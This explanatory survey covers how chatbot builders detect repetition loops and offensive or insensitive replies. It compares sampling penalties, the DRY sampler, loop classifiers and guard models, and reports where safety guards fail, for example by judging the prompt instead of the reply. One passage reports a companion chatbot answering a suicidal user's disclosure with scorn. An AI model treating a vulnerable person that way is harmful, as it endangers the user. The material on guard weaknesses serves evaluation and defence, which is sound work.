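Most chatbots draw the next token from only part of the vocabulary. Under top-p sampling, the software keeps the most likely tokens, in order, until their probabilities add up to at least p, and discards the rest. This prevents very unlikely tokens from spoiling the text. Suppose p is 0.9, and a chatbot that has written "Please hold the line" several times has just written "Please hold the" again. If "line" has a probability of 0.88 and "phone" 0.05, the software keeps both, because "line" alone does not reach 0.9. The chance of choosing "phone" and leaving the loop is then 0.05/0.93, or about 5 percent. If the probability of "line" rises to 0.9, the software keeps only that token and is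 certain to write it.

Chen and Wang call such a position locked. If every position in the repeated text stays locked, the loop continues until the reply reaches its length limit. They tested 11 models with up to 9 billion parameters by giving them texts repeated up to 200 times. With p at 0.9, 71 to 100 percent of the texts were still locked at the end, depending on the model, compared with none without top-p.

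But a loop can last a long time without being locked. If each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 0.999, the model completes the next copy 98 percent of the time and all of the next 50 copies 37 percent of the time. In one test, Qwen3-4B looped to the length limit in 59 of 360 replies with its default settings and in 53 without top-p or any other cut-off.

The standard remedy is a penalty. Before a model computes probabilities it gives each token a score, called a logit, and a penalty lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Subtracting 2 from one token's logit divides its odds by e², or about 7.4. The odds are the token's probability divided by the probability of everything else, so at a probability of 0.9 they are 9 to 1. To have odds of 9 to 1 left after the penalty, the token must start with odds of 9 × 7.39 = 66.5 to 1, which is a probability of 66.5/67.5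 = 0.985. In general, if the penalty on the repeated token is d and its probability before the penalty is q, the position is locked whenever

ln(q / (1 − q)) − d ≥ ln(0.9 / 0.1)

A penalty of 2 therefore frees a token with a probability of 0.95 by lowering it to 0.72, but a token at 0.99 falls only to 0.93 and stays locked. A penalty of 3 raises the locking point only to 0.9945. In Chen and Wang's measurements, the typical token's probability after 200 repetitions was about 0.9975 in the model least prone to looping and higher in the others, so neither penalty would be enough. In ten of the 11 models, a presence penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount from the score of any token that has appeared, left 77 to 100 percent of the texts locked.

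A penalty that grows with each repetition can guarantee an escape from the loop. Suppose the software subtracts 0.5 from a token's score for each time it has appeared, the repeated token's probability has levelled off at 0.9975, and its rivals have not appeared yet. The left side of the formula starts at 6 and falls by 0.5 with each copy. After eight copies it is 2, which is below ln 9 = 2.2, and the position unlocks. The guarantee holds only if tokens not yet in the text keep some probability, because the penalty also lowers the scores of rivals that have appeared.

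The software must also count how often each token appears over a long enough stretch of text. The program llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, counts over only the last 64 tokens by default. This limits how high the count can go, so the penalty stops growing. Counting over the whole text left no texts locked in repetition at the end of the test, while counting over 64 tokens left more than half the texts locked in ten models.

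Lowering the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities, makes repetition worse. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. If the software applies a temperature of 0.7 before top-p, a token with an original probability of only 0.823 becomes the only one it can pick at that position.

### DRY and its blind spot

A penalty on single tokens cannot distinguish a loop from ordinary reuse of "the" or a comma. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (Weidmann, Roush and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler called DRY that looks for repeated sequences instead. When the chatbot writes "Please hold the" again, DRY finds the earlier occurrence and lowers the logit of "line", the token that came next there. The penalty grows as the loop continues. With the usual settings, it is 0.8 × 1.75ⁿ⁻² for n matching tokens, which gives 1.4 for three tokens and about 70 for ten.

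The team tested DRY on three models with up to 7 billion parameters. It reduced the share of steps at which the models extended a repeated sequence of at least four tokens from 12.4 percent to 6.5 percent. A placebo that altered logits equally often, but without checking for matches, left the figure at 12.1 percent. The improvement therefore came from matching sequences, not merely from disturbing the models' choices.

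To protect formatting, DRY stops matching at a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Chen and Wang found that it can therefore miss long repetitions. In a list that alternates between the lines "Size: small" and "Colour: red", for example, DRY never matches more than a few tokens, however many times the lines recur. If the longest stretch without any of these characters has g tokens, the penalty cannot exceed 0.8 × 1.75ᵍ⁻³. For g = 6 that limit is 4.29, so the loop stays locked once every token's probability reaches about 0.9985.

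They tested this by inserting a colon after every g tokens of ordinary sentences and repeating the result. Of the texts that were locked under top-p alone, 61 percent stayed locked under DRY at g = 6, but only 0.2 percent did at g = 8. When they inserted semicolons, which DRY does not treat as breaks, none stayed locked. In ordinary generation by six models, all 199 loops that survived DRY had stretches of seven tokens or fewer between breaks. The gap is serious because data records, tables and quoted dialogue are full of colons, quotation marks and line breaks, and the models looped more on such structured text than on prose.

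Their remedy takes the last 24 tokens, including any colons and line breaks, and counts how many times the same 24 tokens have occurred earlier with the same next token. It applies a penalty of 0.8 at the second recurrence and triples it with each further one, to 2.4, 7.2 and so on. The table shows the results for 1,800 structured replies from five models, together with two tests of Qwen3-4B alone. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and in the copying tasks, the model must repeat a given text exactly.

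| Added to the default settings | Replies with loops, of 1,800 | Loops that reached the length limit | MATH-500 accuracy (%) | Copying tasks completed, of 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 348 | 319 | 83.0 | 126 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8 | 29 |
| DRY and count | 34 | 0 | 69.4 | 18 |
| Count only | 92 | 1 | 83.2 | 76 |

Adding the count to DRY reduced the number of replies with loops from 167 to 34, and the remaining loops ended after a few repetitions. But DRY itself had lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 14 points, because a derivation has to reuse expressions. In one problem, the model correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) but answered (a + 5)(a + 2). When a task required the model to copy a note into every record, it inserted extra spaces into the later copies so that they no longer matched the earlier ones, which made the answers wrong.

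Weidmann and colleagues found that DRY had almost no effect on reasoning, and they consider it safe to leave on by default. In their test on easier school problems, Llama-3-70B was 92.1 percent accurate without DRY and 92.0 percent accurate with it. Their advice does not apply to a small model that reasons at length. For such a model, the count alone works better, since it removed nearly all the endless loops with no measurable loss of accuracy. But it produced fewer distinct items than DRY when writing a long list, and it still interfered with copying.

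### What penalties do to sound text

The older repetition penalties do more obvious damage. A common one, the multiplicative penalty, lowers the logit of every token that has already appeared, dividing it if it is positive and multiplying it if it is negative. When Lazaridis and colleagues raised this penalty to 1.30 on a Gemma 4 model, "I cannot help with that" became "I cannot help with thus". The model had already used "that", so the penalty lowered its logit below that of the unused word "thus".

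The same setting broke computer code. The team asked for a long program in Rust, which uses the command "writeln!" to print a line. After using this command, the model began to invent others, such as "writable!", and at least 20 of 30 programs ended in code that could not run. At a strength of 1.15, all 30 programs were sound, and a larger Gemma 4 model did not show the problem even at 1.30.

Repetition penalties also damage structured data, because its format requires repeating the same brackets, commas and quotation marks. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (2026) reports that 97 percent of a model's replies were valid data records without the penalty, 95.5 percent at a strength of 1.1, and 23 percent at 1.3. In mathematics, the effect depends on the type of penalty. Xie and colleagues found that a frequency penalty, which grows with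 each use of a token, cut one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 90.8 to 43.8 percent, while a presence penalty lowered it by only one point.

These penalties affect every reply, even when there is no loop. A builder can avoid most of the damage by intervening only after detecting a loop.

### Why loops came back with reasoning models

Loops became less common as models grew and developers trained them on better examples, but they returned with reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Pipis and colleagues tested nine of these models on competition mathematics, and all of them looped at low temperatures. With the most likely token chosen every time, OpenThinker3, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, looped in 30 percent of its replies. It had learned from the replies of a larger model, QwQ-32B, which looped in only 4 percent. If OpenThinker3 had learned QwQ-32B's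 behaviour perfectly, it would not loop more often, so the researchers concluded that imperfect learning is a main cause.

They explain how this can happen with a simple calculation. Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher takes the correct next step 70 percent of the time and restates a known fact the other 30 percent. The student cannot tell which of five possible steps is correct, so the best it can do in training is to divide the 70 percent among them, which gives each 14 percent. Restating the fact is easy to learn and keeps its 30 percent, which makes it the most likely action. At a temperature of zero, the student restates the fact, arrives at much the same situation, and restates it again.

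This also fits the finding that harder problems caused more loops. OpenThinker3 looped on 51 percent of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13 percent at the easiest. A higher temperature breaks most loops by making the other steps possible, but it does not make the student better at choosing the right one. The student's replies remained much longer than the teacher's, and Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

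A model often starts repeating itself before any words repeat. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) grouped a model's sentences by their hidden states and found that it was already cycling through the same few groups while its wording still varied. Many of these sentences began with "But" or "Wait", as the model kept returning to a problem it could not solve. Counting n-grams would not detect the repetition at this stage. In *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters returned repeatedly to a step it had already rejected in 48 percent of its failed attempts at competition problems, and in 83 percent at a temperature of zero.

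Duan and colleagues also built 700 tasks designed to cause loops, including long divisions and logic puzzles. The worst-performing open model looped on 62 percent of them, and the best closed model, Claude Opus 4.1, on about 5 percent. These models date from 2025, but developers are still working to prevent loops. *Jais 3* (November 2026) describes an anti-looping training stage for all six models in the family, which range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The stage uses the model's own looping replies as examples of what to avoid.

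Removing the loop does not always give the user an answer. Lazaridis and colleagues applied the same kind of training to a small Qwen model that had looped on 181 of 400 prompts. Afterwards it looped on none, but 113 of those 181 replies still ran to the length limit. In two large Gemma 4 models, they also edited the internal parts that seemed to drive the loops. Exact loops became rarer, but endless self-correction, in which the model keeps questioning a fact in different words, became more common. Total failures rose slightly in both models. The team suspects that the models lacked the facts, which suppressing repetition cannot supply. A builder should therefore count finished, correct replies as well as loops.

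### Word Salad Chopper

Xie and colleagues built a system that detects a loop while the model is writing, cuts it off and has the model finish its answer. They worked with three small reasoning models. When these models answered a set of difficult science questions at temperature zero, more than 55 percent of their tokens were in "word salad", the team's term for passages that nearly duplicate earlier ones.

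To train the detector, the researchers collected 1,000 chains of thought from each model and split them into chunks at the blank lines. They labelled a chunk as word salad if its embedding had a similarity of at least 0.99 to that of any of the previous 100 chunks. They called the first place where several chunks in a row had this label the chopping point. Because they wanted the detector to learn when to stop the model, they then relabelled everything before that point as sound and everything after it as word salad, including chunks that repeated nothing.

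Comparing embeddings during generation would be slow, because each new chunk has to be compared with all the earlier ones. The team instead trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at each blank line. The classifier multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight, adds up the results and flags the chunk if the total exceeds a threshold. This takes almost no time, because the model has already computed the hidden state.

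For the model with 7 billion parameters at temperature 0, the classifier labeled 92.3 percent of the chunks on MATH-500 correctly. Nearly half of those chunks were repeats, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been right only a little over half the time. At temperature 0.6 its accuracy was 88.1 percent, but only about 11 percent of the chunks were repeats, so never flagging anything would have scored about 89 percent. A randomly chosen repeat still scored higher than a randomly chosen sound chunk about 95 percent of the time, so a better threshold might have raised the accuracy.

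When the classifier flags two chunks in a row, the system deletes the text from that point and adds a prompt telling the model to finish its answer within a fixed number of tokens. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's percentage accuracy at temperature 0.6. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Problems | Original | After cutting | After regenerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.76 | 78.24 | 89.69 |
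| MATH-500 | 90.8 | 83.2 | 89.6 |

Cutting alone lowered the GSM8K score by more than 11 points, so the model would have gone on to answer correctly in many of the replies that were cut. Regenerating recovered nearly all of the loss. This makes sense because deleting the copies removes the text that made another copy likely. Xu and colleagues' system similarly removes the repeated passage, but from the model's cache (the stored computations it uses to predict the next token) rather than from the visible text. This reduced the share of looping replies by more than 90 percentage points on prompts designed to cause loops.

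How much Word Salad Chopper shortens replies depends on the temperature. At zero, the model's replies to the science questions became 54 percent shorter, but accuracy fell by 2.5 points. At 0.6, they became 14 percent shorter with no loss of accuracy, while replies to GSM8K became only 3 percent shorter. The models also stopped repeating without intervention more often at 0.6, where only 22 percent of the chunks after the chopping point on MATH-500 were repeats, and some of the text cut there may have been useful. Some replies looped again after regenerating, which is why the token limit matters.

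### Whether the model is "self-aware"

Xie and colleagues' classifier is evidence that hidden states differ consistently between loops and ordinary text. This is weaker than their conclusion that the models are "self-aware" when trapped in a loop, because a classifier could detect the difference even if the model were not aware of the loop. The difference is to be expected, since a model computes its hidden states from the text so far, which in a loop is full of copies. Duan and colleagues found that as a loop continues, the hidden states at matching tokens become almost identical from one repetition to the next. Their linear classifiers told loops from normal text with more than 99 percent accuracy.

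To be aware of its repetition in any useful sense, the model would also have to act on the information. At a temperature of zero, 98 percent of the chunks that the 7-billion-parameter model wrote on GSM8K after the chopping point were repeats, even though the information was in its hidden states throughout. In Word Salad Chopper, the classifier and the cutting software use that information, so Ji and colleagues' term "metacognitive" fits the whole system better than it fits the model.

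Lazaridis and colleagues observed a Gemma 4 model with 31 billion parameters repeating one title while listing the episodes of a television series. It wrote "I am looping", then wrote that it would now list the titles correctly, but it kept returning to the same title for thousands of tokens.

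## Detecting offensive and insensitive content

Whether a reply is offensive depends on people as well as on the text, whereas a reader can usually settle a dispute about contradiction by comparing two statements, and a program can count repeated words. Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) point out in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* that "safe" language varies between cultures and individuals, and changes as events give words new associations. Two careful readers can therefore disagree about a draft without either having misread it, so the builder has to decide whose judgement the checker should reproduce.

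### Offensive wording, agreement and insensitivity

Dinan and colleagues sort unsafe replies into three effects. In the instigator effect, the chatbot itself produces harmful content, as Microsoft's Tay did in 2016 before the company shut it down. In the yea-sayer effect, it agrees with something harmful that the user said, or otherwise responds badly to it. For example, "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but endorses hate when it answers a hateful statement. In the impostor effect, the chatbot gives unsafe advice, for example about drinking while on painkillers, which is more a problem of accuracy than of sensitivity.

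Insensitivity does not fit neatly into this scheme, because the user may have said nothing hateful and the draft may contain nothing offensive. In one of the team's examples, which comes close to this, a chatbot called Alana read out part of a news article containing the words "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which matters only if a child is listening.

A checker can find much offensive wording from the draft reply alone, but to detect agreement with an offensive message, it needs that message too. Even then, simple methods do badly. In *SafetyKit*, Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) built 510 hateful statements from templates, collected replies from five chatbots and tried four ways of detecting agreement. They compared the results with their own labels for 75 replies. Looking for negations such as "don't" failed, with a correlation of −0.09, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no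 relation. For example, one chatbot began over half its replies with "I don't know why you're being downvoted" and then agreed with the user. A classifier that read the reply together with the conversation did best, at 0.61.

The three people who labelled these replies mostly agreed on which ones affirmed the hateful statement, but they all thought this was a poor way to judge whether a reply was appropriate. For example, "I'm not sure what you mean by that" doesn't affirm the statement, but it leaves a clearly hateful remark unchallenged.

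### Writing the policy and labelling replies

A detector needs a written policy on what to flag. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) covers a model that classifies text by whatever policy the builder supplies. It recommends that the policy have four parts: an instruction, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples of each. It suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, advises against words like "generally", and recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person.

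A criterion for insensitivity is more useful when it describes how the draft relates to the user's situation, such as "flag a draft that treats a loss the user has mentioned as good news." "Replies must be kind" leaves the checker to decide what counts as kind. Examples can then show which replies are acceptable. The labelling rubric in *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) marks "Please speak clearly so that we can continue the interview" as impolite, but accepts a reply that mentions a possible microphone problem and asks the patient to repeat the answer. Both replies make the same request, but the impolite one blames the patient for a difficulty that may be a symptom.

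People then label replies according to the policy, and they need to see the conversation to do so. *SimBench* (2025) describes a dataset of this kind, DICES-990, in which raters judged the last chatbot reply in each of 990 conversations. In one, the user says they are fine and the bot answers, "You don't have to talk to me if you don't want to though." Some readers will find that considerate and others passive-aggressive. Each question has an average of 72 answers, from a pool of 173 raters in the United States and India.

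A majority vote usually settles disagreement among raters, but Dinan and colleagues warn in *SafetyKit* that it can erase minority views. Suppose 72 people rate a reply about a group that 12 of them belong to. If 10 of those 12 find the reply offensive and only 5 of the other 60 do, the majority label is still "not offensive".

Recruiting more outsiders would not solve this. *ModelCitizens* (2025) distinguishes missed harm, which only members of the targeted group see, from amplified harm, which outsiders see in content that members consider benign. Total disagreement was highest for content about Black and LGBTQ+ people. Raters' beliefs matter too. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a study in which raters who held more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black remarks as less toxic than other raters did, and posts in African American English as more toxic.

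A builder can keep the share of raters in each group who objected, instead of a single label, but still has to choose a cut-off. *Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) describes one principle for choosing it, the "value dam", which rules out any option that even a small fraction of people strongly oppose. Applied to a checker, this would mean flagging a draft if any group of raters strongly objected to that kind of reply, which would also cause more false alarms.

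A cheaper method is to simulate the raters. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model rate a comment's offensiveness from the perspective of an annotator with given demographics. However, a model's prediction of how a group would react is weaker evidence than its members' actual reactions.

### Word lists, classifiers and guard models

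The simplest detector is a list of forbidden words. A classifier learns from labelled examples, and a guard model is a language model trained to check messages or replies for harmful content. The table gives results from two tests, in percent. The figures are comparable only within each test.

| Checker | Test | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Offensive dialogue | 93.75 | 6.91 |
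| Perspective API | Offensive dialogue | 82.42 | 34.56 |
| Dialogue safety classifier | Offensive dialogue | 70.39 | 49.31 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Custom rules | 100.00 | 2.25 |
| DynaGuard-8B | Custom rules | 88.04 | 68.91 |

The dialogue results come from *SafetyKit*, by Dinan and colleagues, which tested 500 utterances by people and bots. Judging by the percentages, 217 of these were unsafe. The word list caught 15 of them and raised one false alarm, while the classifier caught 107 and raised 45. The classifier was trained on people's judgements of what is "not OK" to send to someone they have just met online, which cover many remarks that contain no forbidden word. These figures are from 2022. Perspective API, for years a standard service for scoring toxicity, is now deprecated.

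Guard models can recognise far more than a word list can, but many have a fixed set of categories. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports results on custom rules, which a builder might write for a particular service. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, which has fixed categories, missed nearly all the violations, while DynaGuard-8B, which takes the rules as input, caught more than two thirds. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy was only 64.1 percent on the AdaGuard team's own test, which covers the actions of AI agents and policies of up to 100 rules.

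*Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard with 3 billion parameters that takes its policy as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this response promote physical violence?" It computes a score z for each answer and converts the two scores into a number between 0 and 1:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The guard flags the text if s exceeds 0.5. The developers trained it on pairs of closely related questions about the same text, one with the answer yes and the other no, so that it could not answer from the text alone. Its F1 averaged 84.9 percent on tests of text safety and was 91.3 percent on a test of fine distinctions between policies, although language models generated the examples in that test. A chatbot builder could ask such a guard, "Does this reply treat the user's bereavement as good news?", but would have to measure how well it answers.

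A guard that receives a policy does not always follow it. *LPG* (2026) reports an experiment that used conversations violating a policy and deleted only the violated rules, so that the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard, changed its verdict to safe in only 36 percent of cases. Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 64 percent, and in 82 percent when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B had apparently learned to recognise what violations usually look like, regardless of the rules it was given.

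Judging a text against several policies at once is harder still. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* counts an answer as correct only if the model judges a text correctly under every policy supplied, and the larger version did so for 46.3 percent of texts. According to OpenAI's guide, a classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better than this model on a given task. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* explains that, for subjects such as self-harm, the company uses small classifiers with high recall to select relevant content and a slower model that reads the policy to review it. A builder without labelled drafts can start with a written policy and train a classifier once there are enough labels.

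### HaloGuard 2.0 and the unread reply

A guard can receive both the user's message and the reply and still judge the reply by the message alone. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) found this problem in their own guard, described in *HaloGuard 2.0*, a network with 0.8 billion parameters designed to stop harmful replies during streaming. At each token, the guard estimates the probability that the reply so far is harmful. It flags the reply if that probability reaches 0.975 at any token or 0.70 at two tokens in a row.

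The team first trained the guard on 478,532 replies organised under 46 safety policies. Of the 144,721 harmful replies, 141,599 (nearly 98 percent) were harmful from the first token. This is typical of such data, because a model that complies with a dangerous request tends to start answering it immediately. A guard trained on these replies can score well by recognising dangerous requests, without learning to notice where a reply becomes harmful.

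To test whether the guard was judging the prompt instead of the reply, the team built 332 pairs of replies to the same prompt, one that stayed safe and one that became harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9 percent of pairs, both replies in 45.8 percent, and neither in 40.4 percent. It never flagged only the safe reply, as a guard that read the replies but judged them badly would sometimes do. A guard that judges the prompt tends to give both replies the same verdict. On the harmful replies, the guard's first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

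Two early attempts at a remedy failed. The team relabelled 19,033 borderline replies as safe without adding harmful counterparts. This halved the false alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe. They then tried pairs in which one model had written the safe reply and another the harmful one. The share of pairs judged correctly rose from 13.9 to 88 percent, but average F1 on six public tests rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognise which model wrote each reply.

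The final corrective set contains 106,043 replies. Each safe reply is paired with a harmful one of similar vocabulary and length, written by the same model for the same prompt. About half of the harmful replies begin with harmless text. The team trained a copy of the guard on this set and then averaged its weights with those of the original. In an earlier round, the retrained copy alone had done worse than the original on the public tests, with an F1 of 69.1 against 72.8, because its scores were bunched together and no single threshold separated harmful from safe replies as well.

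The averaged guard did much better on the six tests, which contain 12,347 replies:

| | Original guard | Released guard |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1 | 72.8 | 83.6 |
| Precision (%) | 74.0 | 84.1 |
| Recall (%) | 69.8 | 80.5 |
| False alarm rate (%) | 23.0 | 14.3 |

This matches the best guards that wait for the complete reply, which have at least five times as many parameters. However, the team based the corrective examples partly on the guard's errors in these same six tests. They blocked copies and near-copies of the test items, but the training still targeted what makes the tests difficult, so the guard may do less well on new material. The team also chose the thresholds on the tests. When they chose them on half of each test and scored the other half, F1 was 83.3. This does not address the first problem, because the corrective examples drew on errors from both halves.

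Averaging also brought back some of the shortcut. In an earlier round, the averaged guard detected 47.6 percent of the harms that began partway through a reply, while the corrective copy alone detected 72.6 percent. Lenin and colleagues report no score on the matched pairs for the released guard, so it is unclear how often that guard still judges the prompt.

About half of the replies in the six tests were harmful. If only one draft in 100 were harmful, the same recall and false alarm rate would mean that about 5 percent of flagged drafts were harmful. The false alarm rate should be lower for ordinary drafts, because the tests include many safe replies to dangerous-sounding prompts, but a builder would need to measure this.

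HaloGuard 2.0 looks for replies that help someone do harm. Its policies count a rude reply that gives no such help as safe, so its scores do not show how well it would detect offensive or insensitive replies. But a detector for insensitivity could also learn to judge a reply by the message it answers. If most replies to sad messages in its training data are tactless, it can learn to flag every reply to a grieving user. Training it on pairs of tactful and tactless replies to the same message, written in similar words, should help to prevent this.

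### Over-flagging dialect, quotation and frank discussion

False alarms often involve particular subjects and groups. Lenin and colleagues found that their original guard flagged "coke" when it meant the drink, as well as "kill the lights". They also wanted it to accept frank answers to legitimate questions, such as a nurse's question about overdose thresholds. Word lists can cause false alarms too. The one in *SafetyKit* includes "twink", so a system that used it could block ordinary conversation among gay men.

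Classifiers can also wrongly flag text because of its dialect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 study of classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets, which were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Human annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect, so some of the bias comes from the labels. Reward models, which score replies during a chatbot's training, have a similar bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that they were on average 4 percent less accurate on texts in African American Language. A chatbot that uses a reward model to choose among drafts may therefore discard good replies in the user's dialect.

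The same slur can be an insult or, among members of the group it targets, an expression of solidarity. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models, four of them built for moderation, on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the relevant communities had labelled about 59 percent of the posts as reclaimed, meaning that the slur expressed pride or closeness. WildGuard, one of the moderation models, flagged all of the reclaimed posts. Across the models, agreement with the community's labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lowest for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

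The annotators had an advantage because their instructions told them to assume that the author belonged to the group, while the models' basic prompt only defined the task. The posts also differ from chatbot replies because a chatbot belongs to no such community. The more relevant cases are drafts that quote a user's words, translate them or explain a slur's history. There is little evidence on how often guards wrongly flag these drafts. In *SafetyKit*, the replies by the chatbot Kuki that all three detectors flagged often repeated some or all of the user's offensive words, but the study does not separate neutral quotation from agreement.

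Adding an exception to the policy can help, but it doesn't always improve the guard's judgement. When Chance and Chang told the guard ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was not a violation, its F1 for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The guard had mainly become more lenient, which also makes it more likely to miss real abuse.

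### Replies that hurt without an offensive word

A specification quoted in *SpecEval* (2025) contrasts two replies to a user whose father died last year and who thinks friends are tired of hearing about it. The bad reply says that the friends probably are tired of it, and that the user can keep dwelling on the death or move on. The good reply says that grief often lasts longer than people expect.

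A chatbot can recognise distress and still reply inhumanely. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports a test in which a chatbot playing a therapist responded with scorn when a middle-aged man first disclosed suicidal thoughts. It told him that others felt "mostly disappointment" in him and listed his failings. The evaluators recorded that the chatbot had recognised the risk. A checker that tests only whether the draft acknowledges a crisis could miss such cruelty.

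Whether a reply is insensitive also depends on its timing. *DIAL* (2025) lists failures of a support chatbot that include invalidating the user's feelings, being cold or too brief, and ending the session just after the user has shared something sensitive. "Take care, talk soon!" is a normal goodbye, but it is hurtful straight after that. Brevity is harder to judge. *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026) found that chaplains communicate through silence and show by their presence that they are listening. A text chatbot has little but its words to show this, which the chaplains considered a particular problem in grief and loss. A checker that rewards longer expressions of sympathy would not solve it. Users interviewed for *SENSE-7* (2025) also disliked unsolicited advice, however warmly phrased.

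Definitions and examples of insensitivity are much easier to find than measurements of how well checkers detect it. There is no established recall or false alarm rate for detecting tactless replies about grief or disability, or replies that offend because of a cultural difference. A builder will have to collect draft replies from the service, ask people with relevant experience to label them, and measure the checker against those labels.

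### The same sentence for two users

Suppose one user tells a chatbot that the children have left for summer camp and that a quiet evening would be a relief. Another says that her husband moved into a care home on Tuesday. Both then write, "First night alone in the house tonight," and the chatbot drafts the same reply, "Enjoy having the place to yourself!" The reply would be insensitive to the second user, though it suits the first.

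A checker that sees only the draft must give both replies the same score. Seeing the latest message as well would not change this, because both users wrote the same words. The checker needs the earlier conversation to accept the reply to the parent and flag the reply to the wife. If she had mentioned the care home only in a separate conversation last week, the checker would need a stored record of it. If she had never mentioned it, no checker could detect the problem, and the chatbot would do better to ask how she felt about the evening.

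The closest measurement of this effect concerns the safety of advice rather than tact. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected replies from three models to questions about health and money. A language model judge then rated the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, with and without a description of the user. For highly vulnerable users, such as people with low incomes and a chronic illness, the average rating fell from about 5 to 3 when the judge was given the description. They did not validate the judge against experts, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

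They also tested whether users could solve the problem by disclosing more about themselves. Adding up to five facts to the question raised the score for highly vulnerable users to almost 4, but judging with and without the full description still produced scores about one point apart. The checker can therefore benefit from knowing more about users than they disclose.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes a way to supply that information. The researchers arranged each user's conversations by date, extracted relevant personal circumstances from the earlier ones and gave the resulting profile to a language model that judged the next reply. To keep the profile useful, they included only lasting traits and patterns, not one-off events. That may suit health advice, but it could remove the husband's move on Tuesday, the one fact that makes the cheerful reply hurtful. A profile for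 detecting insensitivity has to include recent events, and the checker has to consider that they may be out of date.

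## Choosing what does the checking: the model itself, a separate classifier or a reader of hidden states

Suppose a shop's chatbot has told a customer that the shop closes at six, then drafts "Yes, we're open until eight." The chatbot's own model can reread the draft to check for the contradiction, or a separate model or classifier can read it. A small classifier can also read the hidden states that the model computed while writing the draft. These options differ in how much computation they need, what information they can use, and how they usually fail.

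| Checker | Cost per draft | What it has access to | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | A second run, cheaper in the same conversation | The conversation and the draft, plus its stored computations if it continues the same conversation | Approves its own mistakes |
| A separate model or classifier | Small for a classifier, large for a language model | Only the text the builder passes on | Lacks context, or relies on a shortcut from its training data |
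| A reader of hidden states | Almost nothing after training | The writing model's internal activity | Detects something that merely accompanies the flaw |

A model that checks its draft in the same conversation can reuse its cached computations, so it has to read only the instruction to check. In a fresh context it must read everything again, which can take more computation than writing the draft did if the conversation is long. A hidden-state reader needs far less computation than either. If each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers, a linear classifier does 4,096 multiplications per token, while a model with 8 billion parameters does roughly 8 billion.

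However, only someone who runs the model can read its hidden states, and a builder who rents a model over the internet usually receives only text. The builder also has to retrain the reader after changing models, because the same position in the hidden state means something different in another model.

A model that checks its own reply in a second pass needs careful instructions. The critic prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells the model not to assume that an answer is right or wrong, to flag an error only if it can identify one, and not to write a new answer. This keeps monitoring (looking for errors) separate from control (deciding whether to change the answer). The prompt also forbids comments on style, so a developer would have to drop that rule to check for repetition or tactlessness.

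### The self-correction blind spot

Language models often correct an error in a user's message but not the same error in their own reply. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, calls this the self-correction blind spot. A model may miss an error because it lacks the information needed to correct it, or because it fails to use information it has. The experiment separates these explanations by presenting each error both in a user's message and in the model's own reply.

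In the external version, a user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the internal version, the user asks only the question, and the experimenter puts the same statement, "The answer is 3", at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user but ends its own reply without correcting the 3.

The blind spot is the proportion of the model's accuracy that disappears when the error is its own:

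blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an internal error / accuracy after an external error)

Accuracy is the share of items on which the model reaches the right answer despite the error. If a model recovers from 60 percent of external errors and 15 percent of internal ones, its blind spot is 1 − 15/60, or 75 percent. The blind spot is 0 if the model does equally well on both, and negative if it does better on its own errors.

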